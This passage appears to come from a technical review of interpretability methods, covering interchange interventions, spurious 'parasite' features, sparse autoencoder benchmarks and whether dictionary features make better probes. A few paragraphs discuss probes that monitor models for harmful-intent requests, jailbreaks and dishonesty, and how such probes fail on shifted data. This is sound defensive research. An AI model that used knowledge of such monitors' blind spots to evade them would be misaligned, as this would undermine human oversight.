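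Sun and Toneva avoid that choice by testing whether two models work in the same way, without identifying how either one works. They generate variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, then check whether the variants' activations are as similar across the two models as within each one. They tested this on transformers with six known, hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Models that shared an algorithm scored high. Pairs of different algorithms that both began by sorting the list averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting algorithm and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. For the task with two names, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. Those comparisons used circuits that other researchers had already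 found, so the method requires prior mechanism analysis.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that can arise without an extremely flexible map or a dormant direction. A parasite feature joins two directions that are unrelated in the model's computation. One separates the inputs by some property, and the other steers the output. The alignment map links them, so a difference along the first causes a movement along the second.

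Their example is a deliberately implausible hypothesis, that the gender of a subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, as in "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". No competent English model works like this. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is the subject's gender, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and does not affect the output. The second determines the verb, which is plural when this coordinate is positive.

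| | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source, "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after a swap along the first axis | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after a swap along the second axis | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after a swap along the diagonal | 0 | 0.5 | **are** |

The diagonal is the unit vector $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source minus the base is (2, 0), whose component along $u$ is $\sqrt{2}$. Adding $\sqrt{2}\,u = (1, 1)$ to the base gives (0, 0.5), which is on the plural side. Swapping in the other direction moves "The woman" to (0, −1.5), which is still on the singular side. Both results match the hypothesis, so gender appears to control the verb, although the network does not use gender to choose the verb.

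This resembles the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, which Sutter and colleagues treat as a special case. But here the steering direction can be one the model uses all the time, since real sentences do have plural subjects. The model may also use the gender direction elsewhere, for example to choose between "he" and "she". Checking for disconnected or dormant parts could therefore miss the problem.

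Sutter and colleagues proved that parasites exist under fairly ordinary conditions. For a map that is linear and invertible, a swap of one coordinate always has the form

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s - h_b)\big)\,w$$

where $r$ is the direction that the swap reads and $w$ is the direction in which it writes. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same. A general linear map can read gender and write mostly number, and can make the movement larger. The theorem has three conditions:

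- Some direction steers the output, so that an activation far enough along it one way gives one answer, and far enough the other way gives the other.
- Another direction cleanly separates the two classes of input.
- The two directions are not parallel, and the activations lie far enough from the steering threshold compared with how much each class scatters along the separating direction.

The last condition ensures that there is a strength at which a swap between classes pushes every activation across the threshold and a swap within a class leaves every activation on its original side. When all three conditions hold, the false algorithm passes the test on every pair of inputs.

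The gender example would not mislead anyone, since the model's ordinary answers already contradict the hypothesis. Addition is more worrying because people would expect to find a carry. In an earlier benchmark, rotations had failed to find the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B. Sutter and colleagues found one at layer 20 using a slightly more flexible map than ordinary DAS. Their map rotates the activation and then applies a further linear map to only two of its coordinates. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 could change the answer from 91 to 81, as it would in the school method.

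They then removed the two-dimensional subspace from the activations. The model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12 per cent on average. Nearly half of all sums with random digits involve a carry, so accuracy should have fallen far more if the model depended on this subspace to carry. The small difference might still mean that the subspace matters for a few sums.

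In a more telling experiment, the same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy each time. Nobody thinks that Llama has a variable that adds 7 whenever the units reach 10. If the search succeeds as readily for these absurd hypotheses, its success for 10 is hardly evidence that Llama has a carry variable. Llama might still have one, represented non-linearly or at another site.

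### Which checks help

The simplest precaution is to restrict the map. Rotations can't act as arbitrary lookup tables, and in Llama they would have avoided the false carry. But the diagonal swap in the gender example is itself a rotation, and Sutter and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem for rotations. That version has stricter conditions. Because a rotation can't amplify the movement, the classes must lie further apart along the separating direction, relative to how far activations range along the steering direction. Real networks may meet these conditions. On the gender task in GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about as well as the more flexible maps, with best scores of 2.53 and 2.46 on a logarithmic scale where 2.5 is roughly a twelvefold change in relative probability.

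New inputs expose maps that have memorised their training data, as the unfamiliar names did. They are much less useful for detecting parasites, because the two directions are general properties of the model. In one experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues had Llama judge the sentiment of sentences like "The concert was impressive and rewarding", and trained a map so that the topic would control the answer. Swapping in the topic of a sentence about breakfast should then make "negative" more likely, although both sentences are positive. With nouns and adjectives absent from training, swapping topics made the target answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other answer. It is better to use new inputs that change the task or context, because a false match may then predict the wrong answer, but some contexts will always remain untested.

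Ablation tests whether the subspace is necessary, which a successful swap doesn't show. It worked well for the months, where switching off a few neurons that write into the subspace caused a large drop in accuracy. After a small drop, the subspace might still matter in ordinary runs, because later components may compensate or the model may contain a second copy of the variable. A large drop is also ambiguous, because the subspace could be necessary for the task but hold a different variable from the one in the hypothesis. The test doesn't work for a behaviour that the model never shows, such as making verbs agree with gender, because accuracy can't drop.

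The last check compares the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane they had found and recorded the answers. For both the gender task and the carry, real inputs separated along one diagonal of the plane, and the answers changed along the perpendicular diagonal. For genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, so the two directions could coincide. A right angle is therefore a strong warning sign, but a smaller angle does not guarantee that the network uses the variable. The theorem allows parasites whose two directions overlap, which might happen if the model's training data linked two otherwise unrelated properties. Perfect agreement should not be expected even for a real variable,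 because good probes and good steering vectors for the same concept usually point in different directions.

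## Do features learned without labels isolate variables that a model is known to use?

The carry that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama was probably created by their search for it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem less prone to this problem, because they learn their features from ordinary text before anyone chooses a variable to look for. But this helps only if the features correspond to something the model uses. Nobody has a complete list of the variables a language model uses, so researchers test SAEs on ones they already know it uses. If an SAE can't isolate a variable whose role is well understood, there is less reason to trust it to reveal unknown ones.

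### Swapping dictionary features

The test is an interchange intervention that uses dictionary features instead of a learned subspace. Suppose the variable is the country a city is in, the base city is Paris and the source city is Tokyo.

1. Run the model on a text about each city, and use the SAE to turn the activation at the city's name into feature activations, $z(b)$ for Paris and $z(s)$ for Tokyo.
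2. Choose a set $S$ of features to stand for the country.
3. In the Paris run, give the features in $S$ their Tokyo values and leave all the others alone.
4. Turn the features back into an activation and let the model finish.
5. Check that the model now places Paris in Japan, and that it still answers "French" when asked what people in Paris speak.

The swap changes the SAE's reconstruction of the activation by

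$$\Delta\hat{h} = \sum_{i\in S}\big(z_i(s) - z_i(b)\big)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its directions from the variable. Here the directions are fixed in advance, and only the choice of $S$ depends on the variable. Researchers usually make that choice by training a mask, which marks each feature as swapped or not swapped, so that the swaps succeed on a set of training examples.

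Suppose a "France" feature has an activation of 4 on Paris and 0 on Tokyo, and a "Japan" feature has an activation of 0 on Paris and 5 on Tokyo. Replacing both Paris values with the Tokyo values removes 4 units of "France", adds 5 units of "Japan", and leaves a separate feature for the French language unchanged. But if the dictionary has only one feature for everything French, no choice of $S$ can change the country without also changing the language.

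A common score averages how often the chosen attribute changes as it should and how often the other attributes stay the same. A swap that does nothing gets 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, while replacing the whole activation gets roughly 1 and 0. Both average about 0.5, so a score of 0.55 is close to failure.

### Supervised dictionaries as a ceiling

A low score might reflect a flaw in the SAE, or it might mean that no method could isolate the variable at that site. To distinguish these cases, Makelov, Lange and Nanda first built a dictionary from labels and used its score as a ceiling in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024).

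They returned to the task with two names in GPT-2 small, because earlier circuit work had made its variables unusually well known. When John gives something to Mary, the prompt has three attributes: the name that should come next (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two appears first. For each value $v$ of an attribute $a$, the supervised feature is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the overall average:

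$$u_{a=v} = \text{mean}(h \mid a=v) - \text{mean}(h)$$

The overall average plus three such features, one per attribute, approximates any activation in the task. Changing the repeated name from John to Paul then takes one subtraction and one addition:

$$h \leftarrow h - u_{\text{repeated}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{repeated}=\text{Paul}}$$

Makelov and colleagues compared each edit with patching in the activation from a prompt that contains the other name. The edit and the patch produced the same next word more than 80 per cent of the time at every stage of the circuit they tested. This is a weak test for the repeated name, because the unedited model often gave the same word too. For the other two attributes, the agreement shows that simple averages were enough to isolate the variable.

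They then tested SAEs trained on the task's own prompts and SAEs trained on general web text. The test was lenient, because the features didn't have to match any human label and a greedy search could choose different features for every prompt, adding and removing whichever ones brought the activation closest to the target. Editing two to six features in the task SAEs could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that should come next. The general SAEs often needed edits to 32 features or more. These edits sometimes replaced nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed, which would work with almost any dictionary.

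As a control, the team trained task SAEs whose feature directions stayed frozen at random values. These did much worse than the ordinary task SAEs but about as well as the general ones. That comparison is a little unfair to the general SAEs, because the frozen ones were trained on the right kind of sentence, and the team didn't tune any of the SAEs thoroughly. Still, many of the general SAEs' features could be clearly interpreted in terms of names and their order, so a dictionary can be interpretable without giving precise control.

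Two patterns help to explain the shortfall. The first, which the team calls feature occlusion, arises because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately. This favours the largest components of an activation, which need not be the ones that most affect the model's output. One attention head in layer 10 uses both the repeated name and the name that should come next, and deleting either changes the model's preference by about the same amount. Yet the SAEs found clear features for many of the names that should come next and for few of the repeated names, whose supervised vectors were slightly shorter. When the team artificially shrank the longer vectors, the SAEs found more features for the repeated names. The second pattern is over-splitting, in which an SAE breaks a two-valued attribute, such as the order of the names, into many features without a clear meaning.

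### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Other researchers ran similar tests on factual knowledge. In 2024, Huang and colleagues introduced RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. In the same year, Chaudhary and Geiger tested open-source SAEs on factual knowledge in GPT-2 small. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) then combined part of RAVEL with several other tasks in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which has fixed pairs of inputs, a hidden test set and public leaderboards.

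The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections in a model by importance, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking. It measures the faithfulness $f$ of each circuit, which is 1 when the circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer. One score is the area under the curve of $f$, which rewards methods for finding components that help the model answer correctly. The other is the average distance from perfect faithfulness,

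$$\int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections. On the task with two names in GPT-2 small, random circuits have an average distance of 0.75, and attribution patching with integrated gradients reaches 0.03. That method did best overall. In one model it even beat exact patching of every connection, perhaps because exact patching is so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples.

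The other track asks whether a method can isolate a variable, so it bears directly on SAEs. Mueller and colleagues compared five choices of what to swap:

- the whole activation;
- a selection of its individual coordinates, which they call neurons;
- a selection of its principal components;
- a selection of SAE features, from the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope;
- a subspace that DAS learns.

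The same kind of trained mask selects the coordinates, the components and the SAE features. Only DAS also uses the variable to learn its directions. In most tasks, the team tried every layer at a few token positions, and it discarded prompts that the model got wrong.

The multiple-choice tasks show how the swaps separate two related variables. The hypothesis is that a model first computes the right answer's position in the list, then retrieves the letter at that position. Suppose the base question has the choices A, B, C and D, and the fourth is right. The source question has the choices K, P, R and T, and the second is right. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer "B", the second letter in the base, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer "P".

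The scores below are percentages of swaps with the predicted answer, averaged over layers. ARC (Easy) is a set of school science questions.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, ARC (Easy), Gemma-2 2B | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the answer, ARC (Easy), Llama-3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
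| A city's continent, Gemma-2 2B | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| A city's language, Gemma-2 2B | 62 | 54 | 50 | 53 | 45 |
| A city's country, Gemma-2 2B | 57 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
| Carry in addition, Gemma-2 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |
| Carry in addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

DAS did best on every variable here except the carry in Gemma. More surprisingly, although SAEs are meant to provide better units than neurons (here, the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates), the SAE features in Gemma trailed those coordinates by 9 points on the position of the answer and by 2 points on the continent. SAE features are at a disadvantage partly because swapping them can't transfer whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, whereas the coordinates contain the whole activation.

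How far behind SAE features are depends on the task. For the continent in Gemma, SAE features scored 72 and neurons 71 in the best single layer. In Mueller and colleagues' results, SAE features beat principal components on all three city attributes in both models, although the paper describes SAE features as the worst choice apart from the whole activation. It is safe to conclude that SAE features were no better than raw coordinates, and that they were clearly worse on multiple-choice questions.

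Half of the questions about cities ask for the attribute that the swap should change, so a method that changed nothing would get about half of them right. On average, SAE features did no better than this at isolating the country in Gemma, and even DAS did only slightly better.

Every method scored at chance on the carry variable in Gemma. In Llama, DAS averaged 54 and reached 65 in its best layer, which Mueller and colleagues regard as a faint success at most. They suspect that the difference comes from tokenization, because a two-digit number is one token in Llama and two in Gemma. These models may have no carry variable, or they may represent it non-linearly. The result is weak evidence against SAEs, since nobody has established that the models have a carry variable.

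The benchmark also includes the task with two names, and circuit work supports the variables in this task much better. Here the benchmark scores each method by its error in predicting how strongly GPT-2 favors one name over the other. For the repeated name, the error was 2.08 for DAS, 2.35 for selected coordinates and 2.82 for whole attention heads. The team ran no SAEs on this task, so the study by Makelov and colleagues is still the best evidence on it.

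Later supervised methods widened the gap with SAE features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two extensions of DAS that one team entered in a shared task based on the benchmark. One adds a small neural network with non-linear functions, and the other adds a single non-linear function. In Llama, they raised the average score for a city's continent from 75 to 83 and 84, and both raised the score for its country from 58 to 70. The SAE features had scored 64 for continent and 50 for country. On the carry, the simpler extension scored 53, no better than DAS, and the team submitted nothing for Gemma.

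Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear maps can find variables that a model doesn't have, a problem Sutter and colleagues had proved in general. The danger may be smaller here, because the added network operates only during training. Running the same search on a model with random weights could test this.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much an SAE's training contributes to its score by training SAEs with some of their parts held at random values.

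An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. The team froze one or the other, or let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). They then ran the RAVEL test, training a mask to choose which features to swap. These are the scores for one common SAE design, BatchTopK:

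| Version of the SAE | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Directions frozen | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise the comparison in the first column, 0.73 against 0.72, but this difference is well within the variation between training runs. The other two columns provide little evidence about training, because even the fully trained SAEs barely exceed 0.5, the score for doing nothing.

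"Random" is too strong a word for the version that scored 0.73, however. Let $r$ be a feature's random starting direction and $f$ some useful direction at right angles to it. The vector

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

has length 1 and a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 with $r$, so the rule allows it. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has essentially no chance of lying within 0.8 of any given true feature. That is correct, but a direction can be useful without being that close to the true one.

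Completely freezing the directions removed most of the advantage over 0.5, so learning them matters. But the test is not very sensitive to how good they are. When the team tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with a useful direction, the score was still 0.68.

The SAE with a frozen encoder still scored 0.64, even though its features respond to random patterns. It has 73,728 features, so training the mask can pick out ones that happen to respond differently to Paris and Tokyo. Part of any large dictionary's score may therefore come from the number of features and from the labels used to train the mask.

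Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. Some directions occurred much more often than others, as features in real models do. The SAEs they trained had the same numbers as the data, 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time.

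All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, which would normally seem fairly good. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mostly the very frequent ones, while TopK recovered 43 per cent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none.

TopK keeps a fixed number of features for each input, here the 20 most active. BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others, and JumpReLU uses learned thresholds. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves fewer other combinations of directions that reconstruct the data equally well. On real activations, TopK had no such advantage, and its partly random versions again came close to the trained one.

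### Features that match but never activate

Even when an SAE has learned the right direction, the feature may not be active when it should be, because the direction belongs to the decoder and the activation depends on the encoder. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured how often this happens in a tiny model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. For each of the 22 features that the model represents well, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest direction, switched on the true feature alone, and checked whether the SAE feature became active.

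In a deliberately poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 closest matches (77 per cent) were never active, compared with 2 of 22 (9 per cent) in a good one. Bal's abstract describes the 77 per cent as features that passed the usual standard for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but the paper reports this for only one of the 17. The others may have been bad matches. In a more carefully controlled rerun that counted only features above 0.90, 3 of 18 (17 per cent) were inactive in the poor dictionary and 2 of 22 in the good one.

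Bal explained why the two failures in the good dictionary had similarities above 0.999. When a model has too few dimensions, it can store two features that rarely occur together as opposite ends of one line. The SAE learned a single direction for the line. Because SAE activations can't be negative, the SAE feature with that direction was always active for one of the pair and never for the other. The standard measure ignores the sign of the similarity, so it counted the SAE feature as a match for both.

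Deleting this SAE feature does nothing on inputs with the neglected member of the pair, because its activation is already zero. But pushing the activation backwards along the same direction produced that member's effect very precisely, so the direction can be used for steering even though the SAE feature cannot detect that member. Tracking the sign would have caught every inactive match in the rerun, so the fault lies as much in how people score dictionaries as in the dictionaries themselves.

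Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts. Only 7 had a match, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those 7 was never active. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate. A single SAE feature was the closest to 8 different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This suggests either that the dictionary lacks separate features for these concepts or that the concept directions were poor.

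### Is the test fair to SAEs?

Supervised methods train on the variable being tested, so their higher scores are expected. Mueller and colleagues accept this and treat DAS as an upper reference point. False matches, such as the parasites that Sutter and colleagues described, may also inflate its scores. But supervision doesn't explain why SAE features did no better than neurons in the benchmark, because the masks for both were trained on the same labels. If the dictionary had separated the model's variables, an SAE feature should have been a better unit than an arbitrary coordinate such as a neuron.

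A variable might also be split over several features, such as one feature for each country instead of a single "country" feature. This shouldn't matter much when there is enough training data, since a mask can select any number of features. It can matter when there is little, because a mask can't learn to include a feature that is never active in the training examples. The simpler of the multiple-choice tasks has only 110 of them. But the RAVEL task has 100,000, and the SAEs did no better than neurons there either. Splitting also can't fully explain why the general SAEs did so badly in GPT-2, where the search could pick new features for every prompt. The reverse case is more harmful, because if one feature mixes two variables, no selection of features can separate them.

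The researchers, rather than the SAE, may also have divided up the task incorrectly. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark built on human labels could overlook a useful dictionary with different concepts, which is one reason their test of control ignores what the features mean. But the supervised features worked well in the same activations, so the human variables were at least a workable way to describe this model.

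A dictionary might also fail because it is in the wrong place. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out that RAVEL intervenes only at the last token of an entity's name, although a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers. They find the sites automatically by taking pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and using attribution patching to identify the connections that carry the difference. They then build supervised dictionaries at those sites to compare with the SAEs. This objection has less force in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark because DAS and the SAEs worked on the same layers and tokens, so the information was present wherever DAS succeeded and the SAE failed.

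The objection that a particular SAE may just be unlucky is harder to dismiss. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, trained 15 SAE dictionaries on one layer of AION-1, a model that estimates properties of galaxies. AION-1 receives an image and a map of where software has detected objects. If the map is wrong, the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness collapses, even though the image is unchanged. Kendiukhov tried to restore the estimate by adding vectors to the model's activations. The mean difference between activations with right and wrong maps restored 64 per cent of the loss, and a random vector restored 13 per cent. Vectors built from SAE features restored between 26 and 75 per cent, and only 2 of the 15 dictionaries beat the mean difference.

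Changing only the random seed moved the result by up to 18 points. Accurate reconstruction did not predict a good result, since the dictionary that reconstructed activations best restored only 54 per cent. The test used steering rather than swapping, and Kendiukhov chose features by how differently they responded to the two maps, not by their measured effect. But if results vary as much in language models, a result from one SAE per layer, good or bad, is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

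A fairer test would start with a variable the model is known to use, such as the order of the names in GPT-2, at a site where a supervised method can isolate it. Researchers would train many dictionaries there with different seeds, sizes and levels of sparsity. They would compare these with coordinates, principal components and partly random dictionaries, using the same labels and the same limit on the number of units swapped. The test prompts would include names not used to train the masks, and deleting the chosen features in ordinary runs would have to damage the model's performance. If the trained dictionaries then clearly and repeatably outperformed the partly random ones, that would be good evidence that training had found the variable. Choosing the features from their descriptions instead of labelled swaps would be a harder test, but it is closer to how people hope to use SAEs when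 nobody knows the variable in advance.

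## Do dictionary features make better probes?

Dictionary features may be useful in probes even when swapping them fails to isolate a variable. A spam probe, for example, only needs features that differ between spam and ordinary email, whether or not the model uses them. Researchers hoped dictionary features would make probes more accurate and easier to understand, but the evidence is much weaker for accuracy than for ease of understanding.

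### Building the probe

An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every coordinate of an activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested a version that uses only a few dictionary features:

1. Run the model on labelled texts and save the activation at the last token of each one.
2. Encode each activation with an SAE to get the feature activations $z$.
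3. For each feature $i$, compute how much its average activation differs between the two classes, and keep the $k$ features with the largest differences:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\,\text{mean}(z_i \mid y=1) - \text{mean}(z_i \mid y=0)\,\right|$$

4. Fit a logistic regression to those $k$ features, with a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes many of them to zero.

They mostly used 16 or 128 features from dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) point out that the rule in step 3 can favour a feature just because its activations are large.

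Dictionary features might make better probes because they limit the patterns a probe can fit. Suppose a researcher has 20 labelled emails, and each activation has 3,584 coordinates. Many weight vectors will separate the 20 emails perfectly, but most of them rely on coincidences. If the dictionary has a few features that track spam, a probe that uses only those features has fewer coincidences to fit. It should also be less likely to memorise wrong labels, and it should keep working when the style of the emails changes. These benefits depend on the dictionary having the right features.

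An encouraging early result came from *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), in which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on dictionary features and on raw activations to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On prompts translated into other languages or written in an encoding such as base64, the feature probe scored 0.96 and the raw-activation probe 0.90. But on a dataset of human prompts, the raw-activation probe did slightly better.

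### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader test on Gemma-2-9B, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a headline made the front page. They asked whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already had five other methods: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and applies it to the test data. They measured the benefit of SAE probes as the change in test AUC when these probes are added to the available methods.

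With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was the best choice on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. (This can happen because the winner on validation data is sometimes just lucky.)

Kantamneni and colleagues tested harder conditions, where SAE probes should have had an advantage. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, and varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. The practitioner now picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but with no average gain. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this corrupts the validation data too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again did no better.

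To test the probes on shifted data, they trained them on eight tasks and then changed the test texts, for instance by translating them. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. The SAE probes may have relied on spurious features, so the team had one language model describe the top eight features for three of the tasks and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. For the third task, recognising politicians, they write that pruning "increases" the AUC by 0.077 but conclude that the task needs all eight features, so the AUC presumably fell.

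These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. In detecting the phrase "living room", the main feature had a suitable description, "mentions of living rooms", and an AUC of 0.99 on English text. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French text because it did not activate on the French phrase. The feature was narrower than its description, rather than spurious.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Bricken and colleagues had found an advantage for SAE probes. Bricken and colleagues' probes pooled across tokens, taking each feature's highest activation in the prompt instead of its value at the last token. On 60 datasets, pooling this way raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the alternatives from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the alternatives still used only the last token. When the team added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell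 to 8.7 per cent. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), pooling doesn't explain every disagreement in this literature, since studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines.

### Harmful requests and unanswerable questions

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a task that matters for safety. They trained probes to recognise harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests with jailbreaks (additions meant to get round a model's refusals). To test the probes on data that differed from the training data, they used new datasets, new jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capitals.

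An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the shifted set, with an AUC above 0.999. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did very well on familiar prompts but fell short on the shifted ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

One comparison helps explain why. They trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on the number of features. Its AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations when the prompts were familiar, but 0.048 lower when they were shifted. The SAE had therefore discarded information that the probe hardly needed for familiar prompts but did need for shifted ones. Partly because of these results, the team decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

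Ordinary probes don't always work well on new data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) compared them with single dictionary features for detecting whether Gemma 2 recognises that a question is answerable. On the kind of question used for training, ordinary probes were right about 90 per cent of the time and the best single features about 80 per cent. On other kinds, the accuracy of both varied widely. Some features transferred well to questions about celebrities, where the ordinary probe did badly, and both did badly on yes-or-no questions. Good features often existed for the new kinds of question, but a search on the original training data didn't find them. A practitioner would need labelled data from the new domain to choose them, and could use the same data to retrain an ordinary probe.

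Very rare positive examples are a more realistic problem for anyone monitoring a model for misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained several types of probe, including SAE probes with 1,024 features, on between 1 and 10 examples of spam or dishonesty. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of matching the number of positives, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Any kind of probe can use the extra negative examples, so this gain isn't an argument for dictionaries.

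### Would better dictionaries help?

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE released over about two years. Newer types made slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more specific fault. In many models, a few extremely large values put most of the variation in the activations along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many combinations of features, so each training run produces a different set. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The usual quality measure does not reveal the problem, because an SAE can score well by reconstructing the dominant direction. One SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed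 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. The most important features then recurred much more reliably, but probes barely improved. Across four text tasks, the average accuracy of probes with 20 features changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The fault was also mild in the Gemma models, so it can't explain most of the negative results above.

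*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes the weak results of SAE probes to the encoder, which estimates the feature activations in a single step. Its method keeps a learned dictionary but solves for the best sparse combination separately for each input, which takes much more computation. On eight text datasets, SAE features never beat ordinary probes, and the new method scored 92.38 on average, only slightly above the 92.21 of ordinary probes.

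Marks, who had studied truth directions with Tegmark, argued that these experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. He noted that such a classifier might not generalise better even with a perfect dictionary. Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, replied that slightly worse results from the SAE probes would have been acceptable, but such a clear gap suggests that the SAEs lack the right concepts or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent. The probe's worse performance in the reconstruction test supports part of Nanda's reply, because that probe could use every feature.

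The choice of layer may also have favored ordinary probes. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, in which Kantamneni and Engels discuss their results, pointed out that they used the same layer for every task. They chose it because ordinary probes did best there. A concept might be concentrated in a few features at another layer, which would help a sparse probe more than an ordinary one.

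### Positive results

*SAEBER Sparse Autoencoders for Biological Entity Risk* reports that an SAE probe on a protein-design model separated virulent from benign proteins with an AUC of 0.817, 0.054 higher than a probe on raw activations. This result is suggestive at best, because the study used only 275 proteins and the AUC had an uncertainty of 0.10.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained detectors of AI-written text on the COLING collection. For some versions, they kept only features whose descriptions let a language model predict how active the feature would be on new texts, with a correlation of at least 0.7. The table shows AUC as a percentage.

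| Detector | Familiar kinds of text | COLING test set | RAID, another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned as a detector | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Grammar and punctuation statistics | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| SAE features of the original Gemma | 97.8 | 95.9 | 95.3 |
| The same, readable features only | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
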